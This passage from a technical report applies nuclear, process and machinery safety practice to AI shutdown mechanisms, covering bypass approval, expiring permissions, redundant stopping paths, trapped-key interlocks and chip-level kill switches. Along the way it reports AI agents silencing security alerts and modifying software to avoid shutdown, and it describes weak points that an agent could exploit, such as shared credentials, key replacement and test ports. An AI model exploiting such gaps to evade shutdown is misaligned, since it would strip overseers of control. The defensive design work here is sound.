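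- **Two-person approval.** The request gives the reason, the jobs affected, the duration and the compensating measure. Two people approve it, at least one of whom has no stake in the run. No AI agent can approve a request.
- **Expiry.** The service stores the time at which the disarmed state ends, instead of an on/off flag. It compares that time with the clock whenever a stop order arrives, and once the time has passed, it obeys the order. Nobody has to remember to switch anything back on. If the service loses the record, it treats the mechanism as armed.
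- **Alarm.** The operators' dashboard shows the disarmed state prominently until it ends, and a message goes to the security team at the start and at every extension.
- **Manual stop.** The disarmed state blocks only automatic orders. A person can still stop the run at any time.
- **Protected log.** The service sends every change to a separate machine that accepts new entries but never alters old ones. AI agents have no credentials for that machine.
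- **Test before return.** Before closing the request, engineers start a harmless job, send it a real stop order and check that it stops.

The process industry does not normally need a protected log, because a chemical reactor cannot ask for a bypass or edit the record of one. An AI agent doing maintenance might do both, much as an OpenAI agent silenced security alerts during a repair. The clock needs the same protection, because an agent that could set it back could keep the mechanism disarmed indefinitely. Two-person approval is weaker against an AI system than against a careless engineer, because an agent could write a convincing but misleading request.

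Compensating for a bypass is also harder. In the September incident, OpenAI's staff took more than two hours to stop a run, whereas Control Room acts within seconds of an order. Having a person watch the dashboard in place of automatic stop orders would therefore probably fail the 2003 edition's requirement that the replacement reduce risk as much as the original. The company could meet the requirement more easily by making the run less dangerous during the test, for example by cutting its internet access or taking away its tools.

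### Discipline under production pressure

Critics of managed bypasses say that nearly all of these safeguards depend on discipline, which is weakest when a stop would be expensive. The person who approves a bypass often works for the organisation that loses money when production stops. A time limit does little if the same people can extend it. At Chernobyl, the chief engineer approved the bypass of the emergency cooling, but his approval did not keep the bypass short. AI researchers with a deadline and an expensive cluster of processors sitting idle would face similar temptations.

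The River Bend letter supports the critics. Schwencer reported that staff errors had disabled safety systems at nuclear plants "at an excessive rate" over the previous several years. Workers took systems out of service incorrectly, or returned them to service when they didn't work, even though plants had been required since Three Mile Island to have the status of safety equipment independently verified. Schwencer attributed many of the errors to poor procedures, to staff who did not follow them, and to supervisors who lost track of what was working. A second signature is one of the main safeguards in the managed approach, and a similar check had not been enough in one of the most closely regulated industries.

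Marszal is more favourable about well-run systems, saying in the Kenexis podcast that accidents almost never happen when a single-channel safety system is well designed and well maintained. He blames poor design and poor testing for the accidents that do happen. He has worked on the standard since 1994, so his judgment carries some weight. But his claim is close to circular, because investigators can nearly always find something wrong with the design or the testing after an accident. Even if he is right, it is unclear how many organisations maintain their systems well for years.

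A better reply is that some safeguards can work without staff discipline. In the earlier example, staff forgot to end one bypass in a hundred, which disabled the mechanism for 1% of the time. If the disarmed state instead expired after eight hours, forgetting would disable the mechanism for at most about 0.05% of the time with weekly tests and about 0.001% with yearly tests. With automatic indication, nobody has to update a status board either.

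However, expiry works less well for repairs than for tests. If a test overruns, the timer can re-arm a mechanism that still works, but during a repair the mechanism may be disassembled, and re-arming it would then provide no protection. Kenexis notes that the 2016 rule on maximum time does not specify what staff should do if time runs out before they finish. For repairs, the 2003 edition clearly calls for bringing the plant to a safe state, which for an AI system means stopping it.

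This answer brings back the pressure that expiry was meant to remove, since staff who know that production will stop when the time runs out have a strong reason to ask for more time in advance. Designers feel this pressure too. In its guidance on bypass switches, Kenexis considers what should happen if the link between the operators' screens and the safety system fails during a bypass. The safety system could remove the bypass automatically, but this might shut the plant down unnecessarily, so the company prefers to give operators a key to remove it themselves. That is reasonable for a plant with attentive operators, but it again relies on a person remembering to act.

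### Safeguards that are already structural

A few of the measures above limit a bypass whatever people decide at the time. One is the key switch. In the arrangement Kenexis recommends, operators request a bypass on a screen, but the safety system ignores the request unless someone has turned a physical switch wired directly to that system. Turning the switch back removes every active bypass. An intruder who takes over the screens therefore cannot disable the protection while the switch is in its normal position. An AI company could require a similar switch to disarm its shutdown mechanism, so that no agent could disarm it just by sending a command.

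Elliott objects to key switches because they need wiring, anyone can turn one, staff may bypass the wrong device, and a switch keeps no record of who used it. Elliott recommends certified software that logs every bypass and shows active ones to the next shift. The objections apply mainly to systems with a separate switch for each device and no software. Kenexis's arrangement uses both a key and software, so the software can record each request while the key determines whether any request can take effect.

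The manual stop is structural in a narrower sense. The 2003 edition normally requires a way to stop the plant that does not pass through the automatic system's logic, such as an emergency button, and says that bypasses should leave it working. A correctly installed bypass therefore has no setting that disables the button. The button is still useless if nobody notices the danger, or if the valve it shares with the automatic system is under repair.

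Time limits on bypasses are at best partly built into the system, and the industry does not always apply them where they would help most. The 2016 edition requires a defined maximum time, but only a note mentions automatic enforcement and a cap on the number of simultaneous bypasses, as options plants can consider. In an engineering company's design described by Instrumentation Tools, timers end the bypasses used for starting up the plant. Maintenance bypasses, which staff are likely to forget after a repair, have a master key, a cap on their number and an alarm light visible from far away, but people normally remove them by hand.

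Approvals, logs and compensating measures still depend on people following procedure. Even the structural measures fall short of the weak form of structural prevention, which allows the disabled state only when the system is harmless. Once someone has turned the key, a dangerous process can run without its automatic protection until the time limit expires. An AI company could at least enforce that limit. If the shutdown mechanism had not passed its return test by then, the inference engines would refuse all further requests from the affected jobs until it passed.

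## The case for testing without switching the function off

A bypass is most dangerous when a shutdown mechanism has only one channel, because any test or repair then removes all protection. The nuclear industry has long avoided this by building reactor shutdown systems with several channels, which US law requires.

### Criterion 21 and IEEE 603

The General Design Criteria are the US federal requirements for nuclear plant design. Criterion 21 covers the protection system, which shuts the reactor down when it detects a dangerous condition. No single failure may disable this system, and staff must be able to test its channels one at a time while the reactor runs. If staff take a channel out of service, the required minimum redundancy must remain, unless the plant can demonstrate acceptable reliability in another way.

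Criterion 22 adds that the effects of maintenance and testing on redundant channels must not disable the protection. The pump test at Three Mile Island had this kind of effect because staff closed the valves in both pipes, although the criterion covers protection systems, not pumps.

IEEE 603, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, gives more detailed requirements. US rules made its 1991 edition binding on applications for new plants from May 1999. The standard has separate rules for maintenance bypasses and operating bypasses.

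A maintenance bypass takes equipment out of action for a test or repair. Under the 1991 edition, the safety system must still be able to do its job during the bypass, even if one more component fails. The standard makes an exception where there are only two channels and either is enough on its own. With one out, the other has no backup, so the plant has to show that the remaining channel is reliable enough, for instance because the bypass is very short. In these cases, safety depends on how the plant manages the bypass.

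The standard's 2009 edition weakened the requirement to withstand a further failure by changing "shall" to "should". The NRC's draft guide *Criteria for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems*, from about 2015, would have held plants to the stricter 1991 wording, but it never became official policy. In December 2025, the NRC proposed a rule that would adopt the standard's 2018 edition (NRC, 2025).

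An operating bypass switches off a protection that would get in the way at a particular stage of operation. For example, a stop signal triggered by low steam pressure could keep a cold plant from starting. IEEE 603 requires the safety system to refuse such a bypass when conditions do not allow it. If conditions change during the bypass and the plant needs the protection again, the system must remove the bypass automatically. In its 2007 guidance for reviewers, the NRC specifies that the operator "shall have no role in such removal".

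At Chernobyl, the staff's block on the turbine signal was an operating bypass, since normal procedures required it at low power. A plant built to IEEE 603 would have removed the block automatically as power rose, though this would not have prevented the accident.

An AI company could use the same idea when it loads a new model onto its servers. Loading produces so much network traffic that a monitor for data theft might raise a false alarm, so engineers may want to switch the monitor off. If they could switch it off only while no model was running, and the first request to a model switched it back on, the bypass would meet the weak form of structural prevention.

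### Tests on a running plant

Operators most commonly check a reactor's sensors by comparing the readings of channels that measure the same thing, which requires no bypass. A channel that disagrees with the others is probably faulty. If there are only two readings, the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong, so the NRC, in its guidance, asks the plant to explain how it will keep operators from acting on the wrong one.

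Sometimes no single test can cover the whole chain while the plant is running. Staff may then test it in segments, but the segments must overlap. Suppose one test shows that an AI monitor issues a stop order, and another shows that the servers obey an order typed at a console. Both tests can pass even if the link between the monitor and the servers is broken. To detect the broken link, the second test would have to start with an order from the monitor.

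The guidance also rejects any test procedure that requires staff to disconnect wires or attach temporary ones while the reactor is running. Designers therefore have to build the means of testing into the equipment, which removes one of the main reasons for improvised bypasses. Redundant channels may not share a switch for selecting a mode or starting a test, since that switch could affect all of them. In software, one configuration file that puts every monitor into test mode would break this rule.

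### Voting between channels

A mechanism with several channels needs a rule for combining their signals. If a signal from any one channel could stop the system, any faulty sensor might cause a needless shutdown. If shutdown required a signal from every channel, one dead channel would prevent it every time. A common compromise is to require signals from two channels.

Suppose there are three channels, any two of which can stop the system, and each has a 1% chance of failing when needed. If the failures are unrelated, the chance of a given pair failing together is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.01%. There are three pairs, so the safety function fails about 0.03% of the times it is needed.

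During a test, staff can fix a channel's vote at "stop". The system then needs only one more vote, so the safety function fails only if both other channels fail, which happens 0.01% of the time. This makes the function less likely to fail during the test than before it. If staff instead bypass the channel so that it casts no vote, both of the others must work, and the chance that at least one fails is about 2%.

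Setting the channel to "stop" is safer but makes needless shutdowns more likely. The table adds a four-channel design and assumes that each channel also has a 1% chance of wrongly voting to stop during the period.

| Design | State | Fails to stop when needed | Stops needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three channels, two votes needed | All in service | 0.03% | 0.03% |
| | One set to "stop" | 0.01% | 2% |
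| | One in bypass | 2% | 0.01% |
| Four channels, two votes needed | All in service | 0.0004% | 0.06% |
| | One set to "stop" | 0.0001% | 3% |
| | One in bypass | 0.03% | 0.03% |

The fourth channel lets staff bypass one while the other three work as a fully functioning three-channel system, which still performs the safety function if any one of them fails. With only three channels, a bypass leaves two that must both work, so a single failure disables the mechanism.

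Under the NRC guidance, a computer-based safety system should automatically set the affected channel to "stop" when a sensor fails, unless the operator has already put that channel in bypass.

Even the less safe option is much better than bypassing a single-channel mechanism. If staff bypass each of three channels for one day a year, the yearly average probability of failure rises by about 0.016 percentage points. Bypassing a single-channel mechanism for one day raises it by about 0.3 points.

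This advantage disappears if staff bypass two of three channels at once, because the remaining channel can't supply the two votes required. Under the NRC guidance, a plant may restrict access to the bypass controls by administrative control, meaning rules about who can use them and permission from the control room. A multi-channel design makes one forgotten bypass much less dangerous, but it falls short of the strong form of structural prevention unless something stops people from disabling too many channels.

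### Failures with a shared cause

The figures in the table also hold only if the channels fail independently. In practice, one cause can disable them all, such as the failure of a shared power supply or a technician adjusting every channel wrongly.

Suppose a tenth of each channel's failures come from a cause that affects every channel. The chance of a shared failure is then a tenth of 1%, or 0.1%. This is more than three times the 0.03% from the voting calculation, and adding channels does not reduce it.

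| Share of failures with a shared cause | Three channels | Four channels |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 0.0004% |
| 1% | 0.04% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.12% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.51% | 0.50% |

Once shared causes account for more than about 3% of the failures in the three-channel design, they are a greater risk than separate failures that happen to coincide. Beyond that point, engineers gain more by making the channels different than by adding another channel. Criterion 22 therefore requires designers to use diversity "to the extent practical", for example by choosing components that work on different principles.

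Software makes the problem worse because identical copies of a program contain identical bugs. Digital equipment can also combine functions that used to have separate hardware. The NRC (2021) holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely shared failures are in digital control systems, although engineers can study their consequences. The percentages in the table therefore show how much depends on the shared cause and are not estimates for a real system.

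US regulators have nevertheless become more flexible. The NRC's *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (2025), another draft, requires plants to address shared failures but lets them use methods other than diversity. A finding that a shared failure is very unlikely can count in a plant's favour, case by case, but the plant will need better evidence than the traditional analysis that the NRC considered inadequate in 2021.

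AI monitors built on the same model are likely to have many of their failures in common. If three identical copies of Anthropic's monitor had voted on each simulated attack, they would presumably have missed the half that a single copy never caught. Different models might do better, but they may share blind spots if their training data was similar. A detector that does not use a language model, such as a limit on outgoing network traffic, would be more independent.

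### Permission that expires

All these channels stop a system by sending it a signal. Designers can instead make the system run only while it keeps receiving permission, so that it halts if a cable breaks or someone forgets to finish a repair. This is called default to stop, or fail-safe design. Criterion 23 similarly requires reactor protection systems to go into a safe state, or another state shown to be acceptable, if they lose power or become disconnected.

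Whether stopping is safe depends on the machine. According to the NRC guidance, the functions that shut down a reactor should typically fail by shutting it down, but many of the pumps and valves that respond to accidents should stay as they are. An AI research job can usually halt without hurting anyone, but an AI system that helps to run a hospital or a power grid might need to hand over gradually to other equipment.

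The operating licence that the Center for a New American Security proposed in 2024 would apply default to stop to AI chips. A chip would halt unless an authority kept renewing its licence. A simple version could work as follows:

1. The chip sends the licensing authority its serial number and a new random number.
2. The authority replies with a licence that contains both numbers and a time limit. It signs the licence with a secret key, so nobody else can produce a valid one.
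3. The chip checks the licence and runs until its internal timer reaches the limit.
4. The chip asks for a new licence before the old one runs out, and halts if none arrives.

The random number keeps anyone from reusing an old licence. The authority can stop a chip just by refusing to renew its licence. By contrast, a hardware kill switch that waits for a stop command fails if somebody blocks the command.

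The length of the licence determines how quickly the authority can stop a chip. If licences last 24 hours and chips renew them only when they expire, a chip keeps running for 12 hours on average after the decision to stop it. That is far too slow for an incident like the one at OpenAI in September. A one-minute licence would be fast enough, but a one-minute failure of the licensing service could then halt every chip.

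When technicians take the licensing service down for repair, they do not create a bypass. The chips use up their licences and then stop. But stopping is expensive, and attempts to avoid it could bring the bypass back:

- **Long licences.** Staff might issue week-long licences before a planned repair so that work can continue. For that week, the authority cannot stop the chips by refusing to renew. Laboratories that test chips offline may want long licences too, and a test licence that works on any chip could end up in a working data centre.
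- **Maintenance keys.** A technician may need to run a faulty chip without a licence to find out what is wrong with it. A key that turns off the licence check is a bypass, and if the same key works on every chip, a thief could use it to free all of them.
- **Replacement software.** A repair may install a version of the chip's internal software that lacks the check or trusts a different authority.

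Designers could limit each test licence to one chip and a few hours of running time, with the chip counting the hours. They could also make each maintenance key work on only one chip. These limits would apply automatically, but the authority could still issue a thousand such licences, so it would need its own rules and records.

The scheme also needs testing. Renewals show that the licensing service works, but not that a chip would stop if its licence expired. A chip that fails to enforce the time limit behaves like a working one as long as new licences keep arriving. To find such faults, staff have to let some licences lapse and check whether the chips stop. They can do this with a few chips at a time, without a bypass.

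As of 2026, the chip licence still appears to be a proposal. The closest known equivalent in use is OpenAI's Control Room, but its check runs in software that OpenAI can change. The company running the data centre would find it harder to remove a check built into the chip.

### Three stopping paths for an AI cluster

A hypothetical design combines several channels with a default to stop. Suppose a company runs AI agents on a cluster of 1,000 servers and can stop them in three ways. As in Control Room, the inference engines can reject requests. The network switches can also disconnect the servers, and separate controllers can turn off their power.

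Each of the three paths can stop the agents by itself, so the paths do not vote. Voting is more useful among the monitors, because false alarms start there. If each path fails 1% of the time and the failures are unrelated, all three fail together 0.0001% of the time. With one path out for repair, the other two fail together 0.01% of the time.

The company divides the cluster into 20 groups of 50 servers. Every working day, staff move the real work off one group, start a harmless job there and stop it through one of the paths. Testing every path on every group takes 60 tests, or 12 weeks. A one-hour test uses about 0.2% of the cluster's capacity for that day.

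These tests carry out the real stop, so nobody has to block the last step or remember to restore it. Staff can repair the paths in the same way, taking one path out of service for one group while the other two paths still cover that group.

The company also has to control what happens after a test or repair. Under the NRC guidance, safety equipment should not leave its safe state merely because power has returned. In an AI cluster, a stopped job should likewise stay stopped until someone approves restarting it. Otherwise, a technician who restores a power controller might restart an agent that a colleague deliberately shut down.

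### Full stops and false stops

A successful test on 50 servers does not prove that the company could stop all 1,000. The network might fail to deliver so many orders at once, or scheduling software might move jobs from a stopped group of servers to another group. Only stopping all 1,000 tests the final step completely. Emergency cooling at nuclear plants is difficult to test for the same reason. Criterion 37 of the nuclear rules calls for a test of the whole sequence "under conditions as close to design as practical", which allows a test that falls short of a real emergency.

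One reply is that partial tests find many faults early, so full shutdowns for testing can be less frequent. In the process industry, staff may move a large shut-off valve slightly to check that it is not stuck, without interrupting the flow. In the report's first example, with yearly tests, hidden faults disabled the AI shutdown mechanism 5% of the time. If a weekly partial test found 70% of those faults and the yearly full test found the rest, the figure would drop to about 1.6%. Most of the remaining downtime comes from faults that only the full test can find, so more frequent partial tests would hardly help.

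A company can also schedule full drills for times when a stop would disrupt little work, such as the gap between two training runs. Even during a run, the loss is limited because training software regularly saves its progress and can resume from the last save. A four-hour stop once a year would use about 0.05% of the cluster's annual capacity. That seems a small loss for proof that the last step works, although a drill at a quiet moment may miss faults that appear only under a full load.

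False stops are a more persistent problem, because each additional path can also stop the cluster by mistake. If each path has a 1% chance of causing a false stop each month, three paths together have about a 3% chance. The lost work costs money, and frequent interruptions encourage people to weaken the mechanism, as Uber did with its car's emergency braking.

Companies can reduce false stops by requiring two monitors to agree. This helps only if missing a real alarm is less of a risk than the false stops, which may not be true for the most dangerous systems. For those systems, it is better to let one monitor pause a single job and require a second monitor to agree before stopping the whole cluster. A false alarm then interrupts less work, and a real one still gets an immediate response.

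### Separate administration

The three paths use different equipment, but in many companies the same administrators would manage them through the same login system. If nobody can operate any of the paths without that system, and it is unavailable or under an intruder's control 0.1% of the time, the whole mechanism fails at least 0.1% of the time, compared with the 0.0001% calculated for three independent paths. That is at least a thousand times as often.

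The comparison may even be too favourable, because it treats failures as accidents. An AI agent trying to avoid a shutdown, or an intruder helping it, would look for whatever the paths have in common, such as a single administrator's password, which would be more useful to them than any weakness in the switches or power controllers. All three paths would also fail to stop the agent if they covered only the company's own servers and it had copied itself elsewhere.

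The remedy is to give each of the three paths its own administrators and login system, and to keep AI agents' credentials out of all of them. This is expensive, and a small company may not have enough qualified staff. It could give one path to an outside firm, such as the data centre operator, which already controls the power. The firm would need clear instructions about whose stop commands to obey.

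Data links between the paths and the rest of the company need similar care. For new reactors, the NRC's draft from about 2015 would have allowed data to travel only from a safety system to ordinary computers while a channel was operating. Hardware, not software, would have enforced the direction. In its 2025 draft, the NRC mentions a one-way device as one acceptable way to block unauthorised electronic access. An AI company could use such a device to show the state of each stopping path on a dashboard without letting anyone change it from there. Stop orders would need a separate input that could carry nothing else. Technicians could connect a computer to a path only after taking that path out of service, while the other two provided protection.

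The company would still have to keep people from taking two paths out of service at once. A central program could refuse the second request, but it would have to communicate with every path, so a fault in it might affect them all. A simpler solution is a single physical key that fits the maintenance panels of all three paths and stays locked in a panel until that path is back in service.

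## The case for physical limits on disabling

People who favour physical limits assume that if software or staff can switch off a shutdown mechanism, it will eventually be off when somebody needs it. They want equipment that makes this physically impossible, because approvals, time limits and extra channels all still allow it.

AI agents strengthen the case for physical limits. An agent needs broad access to be useful for maintenance, and the software that restrains it often runs on the same computers. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma and Forzani, 2026) treats such an agent as a possible insider threat, like an employee who misuses legitimate access, and proposes enforcing limits inside the chip, below any layer the agent can reach. Models have already modified software to avoid a shutdown, as Malek (2026) notes in *The AI Kill Switch*.

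### The trapped-key interlock

The simplest physical limit is a key that can be in only one place at a time. In 1875, James Edward Annett of the London, Brighton and South Coast Railway patented a key that fitted two locks and could be removed from a lock only when that lock was closed. Because there was just one key, railway staff could never have both locks open at once.

Factories use the same principle to protect workers from machines. A trapped-key interlock, as manufacturers such as Sentric Safety Group (2022) describe it, works roughly as follows:

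1. A worker switches off the machine's power. Only then does the key come out of the power switch, and without the key the switch stays locked off.
2. The worker puts the key into the lock on the machine's guard. The guard opens, and the lock traps the key for as long as it stays open.
3. When the work is done, the worker closes the guard and gets the key back.
4. The worker returns the key to the power switch and turns the machine on.

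A machine with several sources of energy needs a key exchange, a box that takes in one kind of key and gives out another. Fortress Safety's *What is Lockout / Tagout (LOTO)?* describes an exchange that releases the access keys only when every source is off. If several people enter a danger zone, each can carry a key that the system needs to restart. The right number of keys depends on the machine and on how many people need protection, according to *Locking devices*, guidance from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator.

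In the earlier example, forgetful staff left a shutdown mechanism off 1% of the time without anyone noticing. If a worker forgets to close a trapped-key guard, however, the machine stays off. The mistake delays production without removing protection, and somebody soon asks why the machine isn't running.

A trapped-key interlock can also work without software or electronics. Purely mechanical ones are widespread at STFC, the council that runs several of Britain's national laboratories. They depend on nobody having a spare key. Workers sometimes defeat interlocks of all kinds, and copying the key is an obvious way to defeat this one. The international specification for these devices, *Safety of machinery*, has sections on key reproduction, emergency release and a plan for where each key goes.

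The key also shows only that someone has operated the switch. The machine could still be getting power through a second cable. SafeContractor's *Guidance Note 14* therefore warns against relying on an interlock alone to isolate equipment, and advises workers to try restarting the machine before they begin a repair.

### Modes that impose their own limits

Some work can't be done with the power off. For example, a technician adjusting a robot may have to watch it move with the guard open. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which sets safety requirements for machinery, has a rule for such cases. The regulation applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The EU changed its AI legislation in July 2026 but did not change this date, according to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an article from EUROGIP, a French organisation concerned with occupational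 risks.

If a machine has to run with a guard open or a protective device disabled, the switch that selects this mode must impose four restrictions at the same time. The regulation excludes most information technology equipment, so it does not bind operators of AI servers, but they could use the rule as a model. The last column of the table is a hypothetical translation of the restrictions to AI servers.

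| Restriction | Example on a machine | Possible equivalent in an AI cluster |
|---|---|---|
| All other modes are off | Nobody can start automatic production while a technician is reaching into the machine | Ordinary jobs cannot run on the servers under test |
| Hazardous functions need a control with "sustained action" | The machine stops when the technician lets go of a button | The model produces output only while an engineer holds a switch |
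| Hazardous functions run only in "reduced risk conditions", without hazards from linked sequences | The machine moves slowly, one step at a time | The model has few processors and no outside network, and it pauses after each action |
| Nobody can trigger hazardous functions through the machine's sensors | A hand passing a light sensor does not start a cycle | An incoming message does not start an agent |

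Low speed is a familiar way to reduce the risk, but the regulation leaves the choice of method to the manufacturer. If a machine cannot meet all four conditions at once, the selector must activate other measures that make the area safe to work in.

The rule is strong because the switch that disables the protection also imposes the restrictions, so a technician cannot do the first without the second.

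The held-down button is less useful for AI than for machines. A slow robot arm moves a few centimetres in the time it takes a technician to let go, whereas an agent might send hundreds of requests before an engineer realises that something is wrong. An AI maintenance mode would therefore have to rely mainly on limiting what the agent can access.

Physical limits could also make the agent slower. Ma and Forzani propose circuits that restrict parts of a chip's memory system while it runs. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, a common data-centre chip, cutting one property of a shared cache to an eighth reduced the speed of prompt processing by 80%, so an hour of that work would take five hours. It hardly affected how fast the model wrote answers. Making the same cache respond eight times more slowly mainly slowed the writing of answers. Slowing the agent gives people more time to intervene, but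 a single harmful command can do the same damage at any speed.

### An emergency stop that no mode can block

Under the same regulation, a machine's emergency stop must be available and working "at all times, regardless of the operating mode". The selected mode takes priority over every other mode, but not over the emergency stop. Hand-held machines are exempt, as are machines where an emergency stop would not reduce the risk.

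Engineers can meet this requirement through the wiring. In a simple design, current runs through the stop button to an electromagnet that holds the main power contacts together. Pressing the button cuts the current, so the magnet releases the contacts and a spring pulls them apart. The mode selector is on a separate circuit, so none of its positions can keep the power on. The design is fail-safe because a broken wire to the button also stops the machine.

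Under the regulation, once someone has pressed the button, the stop command stays in force until a person deliberately releases it. Releasing it permits a restart but does not cause one. A stop can therefore be reversible even if nobody can block it.

An AI company could wire a button directly to the controllers that cut power to its servers. No test mode in the company's software could then block the button, as one could block a manual stop that runs through a service such as Control Room. Even so, the regulation treats emergency stops only as a backup to other protection.

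### Proposals for switches in AI hardware

At the AI Infra Summit in Santa Clara, California, in September 2025, OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, called for safety features to be built into hardware. Gülen (2025), in *OpenAI hardware chief calls for kill switches to counter devious AI models*, reported that Ho argued current safety work relies too much on software and assumes that operators can always pull the plug. Ho said he wanted to be sure of this because "the models are really devious", though he did not claim that operators can't.

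According to The Next Platform's *OpenAI Lays Out The Principles Of Global-Scale Computing*, Ho proposed real-time kill switches in the system that coordinates a cluster's work, sensors in the chips to detect unusual patterns of computing and memory use, and protected areas of the processors to enforce safety policies. The sensors and protected areas would clearly be built into the hardware, but the kill switches may be software that an administrator can change.

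*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists kill switches on chips and limits on connections between chips among the controls a data centre could use. Berkman Klein Center (2025) describes Guillotine, a design by James Mickens, Sarah Radway and Ravi Netravali for a containment system with no connection to outside networks. Its hardware enforces the isolation, and its fail-safes resemble those of a nuclear plant.

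Forzani (2026), in *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, worked out a switch in more detail. This senior thesis at Princeton University describes a small module inside a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most AI models. The module has no software interface through which anyone could bypass it. It works in these steps:

1. A trusted monitor outside the chip decides that the AI system must stop and sends a 64-byte trigger.
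2. The module uses a secret key stored on the chip to check that the trigger came from the monitor and that nobody altered it.
3. The module compares a number in the trigger with its own counter and rejects old messages, so an attacker cannot record a trigger and use it again.
4. If both checks succeed, the module disables or slows the chip's computing.

The checks take about 1,376 clock cycles, or roughly a millionth of a second on a chip that runs at 1.4 billion cycles a second. The module would occupy less than a millionth of a GPU's area, so neither speed nor size is a serious objection to it.

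The evidence is preliminary. Forzani wrote the design in hardware description code, which specifies a chip's circuits, and verified it on two small open GPU designs, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. The module accepted genuine triggers, rejected repeated ones and switched computing off and on as intended. Nobody has reported building it in silicon, where a manufacturing defect could disable it. Commercial GPUs are also far more complex than either test design.

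The module's speed would also have made little difference in OpenAI's September incident, where most of the delay came during the human response. The module's main advantage is that neither an agent nor an administrator could turn it off with a command. But someone could still switch off the monitor or keep the trigger from reaching the chip.

### Testing, re-keying and repairing a switch on a chip

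A switch that nobody can bypass still needs testing, and Forzani's design seems well suited to it. Because the module can restore computing after a shutdown, staff can send a real trigger to one chip, check that it stops and then turn it back on. If a company with 10,000 chips took each one out of use for one minute a year, the tests would use about 0.0002% of its capacity, and all but one or two chips would be working normally at any moment.

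Testing individual chips matters because a stop order has to succeed on every one. If one switch in a thousand has a hidden fault, a stop order to 10,000 chips leaves ten running. Staff would need another method, such as cutting the power, to stop those.

If each valid trigger of the switch reverses the chip's state, an operator who sends a stop twice to be sure would restart the chip. Separate commands for stopping and restarting would avoid this, and a restart could require a different key. This would also help against attackers, because a forged restart defeats the mechanism and is therefore more serious than a forged stop, which interrupts work.

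Keys are harder to manage than tests. In Forzani's design, the monitor and the chip share a secret key, so anyone who steals it from either can forge triggers. If every chip holds the same key, one theft exposes them all, but giving each chip its own requires the monitor to store thousands of keys safely.

Sooner or later the secret key will leak, and the company will want to replace it. If the key is permanent, the company has to replace the chip. If staff can install a new key, anyone who gains access to that procedure can install a false one, and the chip will stop responding to the real monitor. Changing the key is therefore a way to disable the switch, even though the module has no bypass command.

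One possible compromise is to store several keys in the chip at the factory, with only one active at a time. To retire the active key, the company sends a command authenticated with the next key, which it has kept offline. The chip then destroys the old key and starts using the new one. An intruder who steals only the active key cannot replace it, but the chip eventually runs out of keys.

Public-key cryptography would remove part of the problem. The chip would hold only a public key, which can verify a trigger but cannot produce one, so stealing that key would be useless. Ma and Forzani mention earlier work that used this approach for kill switches. The monitor's private key would still need protection, and the company would need a way to replace it.

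Chip repair is simple because technicians cut the server's power and replace the faulty part rather than fix circuits inside the chip, and an unpowered chip is harmless. The external monitor is the weak point. It will need updates and repairs, and while it is out of service, the chips keep working and no shutdown trigger arrives. A chip that needed a regularly renewed operating licence would stop instead. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) discusses licences of this kind. Without such a default to stop, someone could bypass even a perfect switch on the chip by disabling the equipment that controls it.

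### Closing a chip's test ports

Chips usually have test ports, which engineers use to read and change a chip's internal state. Manufacturers need them to find defects. But a person with physical access and the right equipment might use a test port to overwrite the key or turn off the stop circuit, even if the switch has no software interface.

A manufacturer can close the port for good by burning a fuse, a tiny element in the chip that can't be restored. *Designing the Hardware Off-Switch for AI Accelerators*, an article by the engineering company Promwad, describes a related scheme in which each chip passes through development, production and return-for-repair states. In the production state, the chip permanently disables the kind of testing that could interfere with its operation. After a kill event, it runs only recovery software with a valid signature, and the test functions stay locked.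 The chip also blocks the installation of old versions of its internal software, since an attacker could exploit flaws that newer versions have fixed.

Closing the port makes faults harder to diagnose. If a chip fails to stop during a test, engineers could use an open port to find out whether the key, the counter or the circuit is at fault. With the port closed, they may know only that the chip did not stop, and they may have to scrap a processor whose other parts all work. This matters most if many chips share a design flaw, because engineers would have to find it without looking inside the failed chips. Accident investigators would face the same obstacle.

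A special state for returned chips avoids some of this loss, but whatever opens the port becomes a maintenance key. The manufacturer could make the change irreversible by having the chip burn a second fuse when it enters the repair state, which would permanently prevent it from running AI models. Engineers could then examine its circuits, and a thief who used the same procedure would get a useless chip. This would meet the weak form of structural prevention, because the protection could be off only when the chip was harmless. The company would lose every chip it examined, so it would probably open only a sample.

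### A trapped key for a GPU hall

A trapped key can protect a whole room of chips, whoever made them. The following illustration is hypothetical.

Suppose a company has 1,000 GPUs in one hall. A stop controller can cut their power, either all at once or one rack at a time. Technicians reach the controller through a service panel, and while they work on it, it may be unable to stop anything. Two fibre-optic cables connect the hall to the outside world, and each passes through a mechanical disconnector with its own trapped key. A repair goes as follows:

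1. The technician opens both disconnectors, which break the connection. Each releases its key and locks in the open position.
2. The technician puts both keys into a key exchange. The exchange traps them and releases a third key, which fits the service panel.
3. The panel opens and traps the third key until the technician closes it again.
4. After the repair, the technician closes the panel and returns the third key to the exchange.
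5. The controller cuts the power to one rack that is running a harmless job. Only if this test succeeds does an electrical lock release the two network keys.
6. The technician reconnects the hall.

For some repairs, the technician may prefer to turn off the hall's main power. The main switch would hold its own key to the same panel and release it only in the off position. Backup batteries and generators would need their own switches, linked through another key exchange, because they could otherwise keep the hall running after the main switch was off.

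With ordinary trapped keys, a closed panel shows that the technician has finished, but not that the controller works. Step 5 therefore tests the controller, and the hall stays offline if the test fails. A fault in the electrical lock would normally keep the hall offline too, so the usual result of a failure is lost working time, not an unprotected hall.

Cutting only the network makes the arrangement much less disruptive, because a training run that needs no outside data can continue. Two four-hour repairs a year would isolate the hall for 0.09% of the time. If the hall serves customers, the company would first have to move that work to other halls. It would also need a separate controller for each hall, because repairing a shared controller would require isolating all of them.

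The key prevents only unauthorized changes made through the panel. If an administrator can change the controller's settings over the network, an agent with the administrator's password can too, without the key. The controller should therefore accept new settings and software only through a socket behind the panel, and its network input should carry only stop orders.

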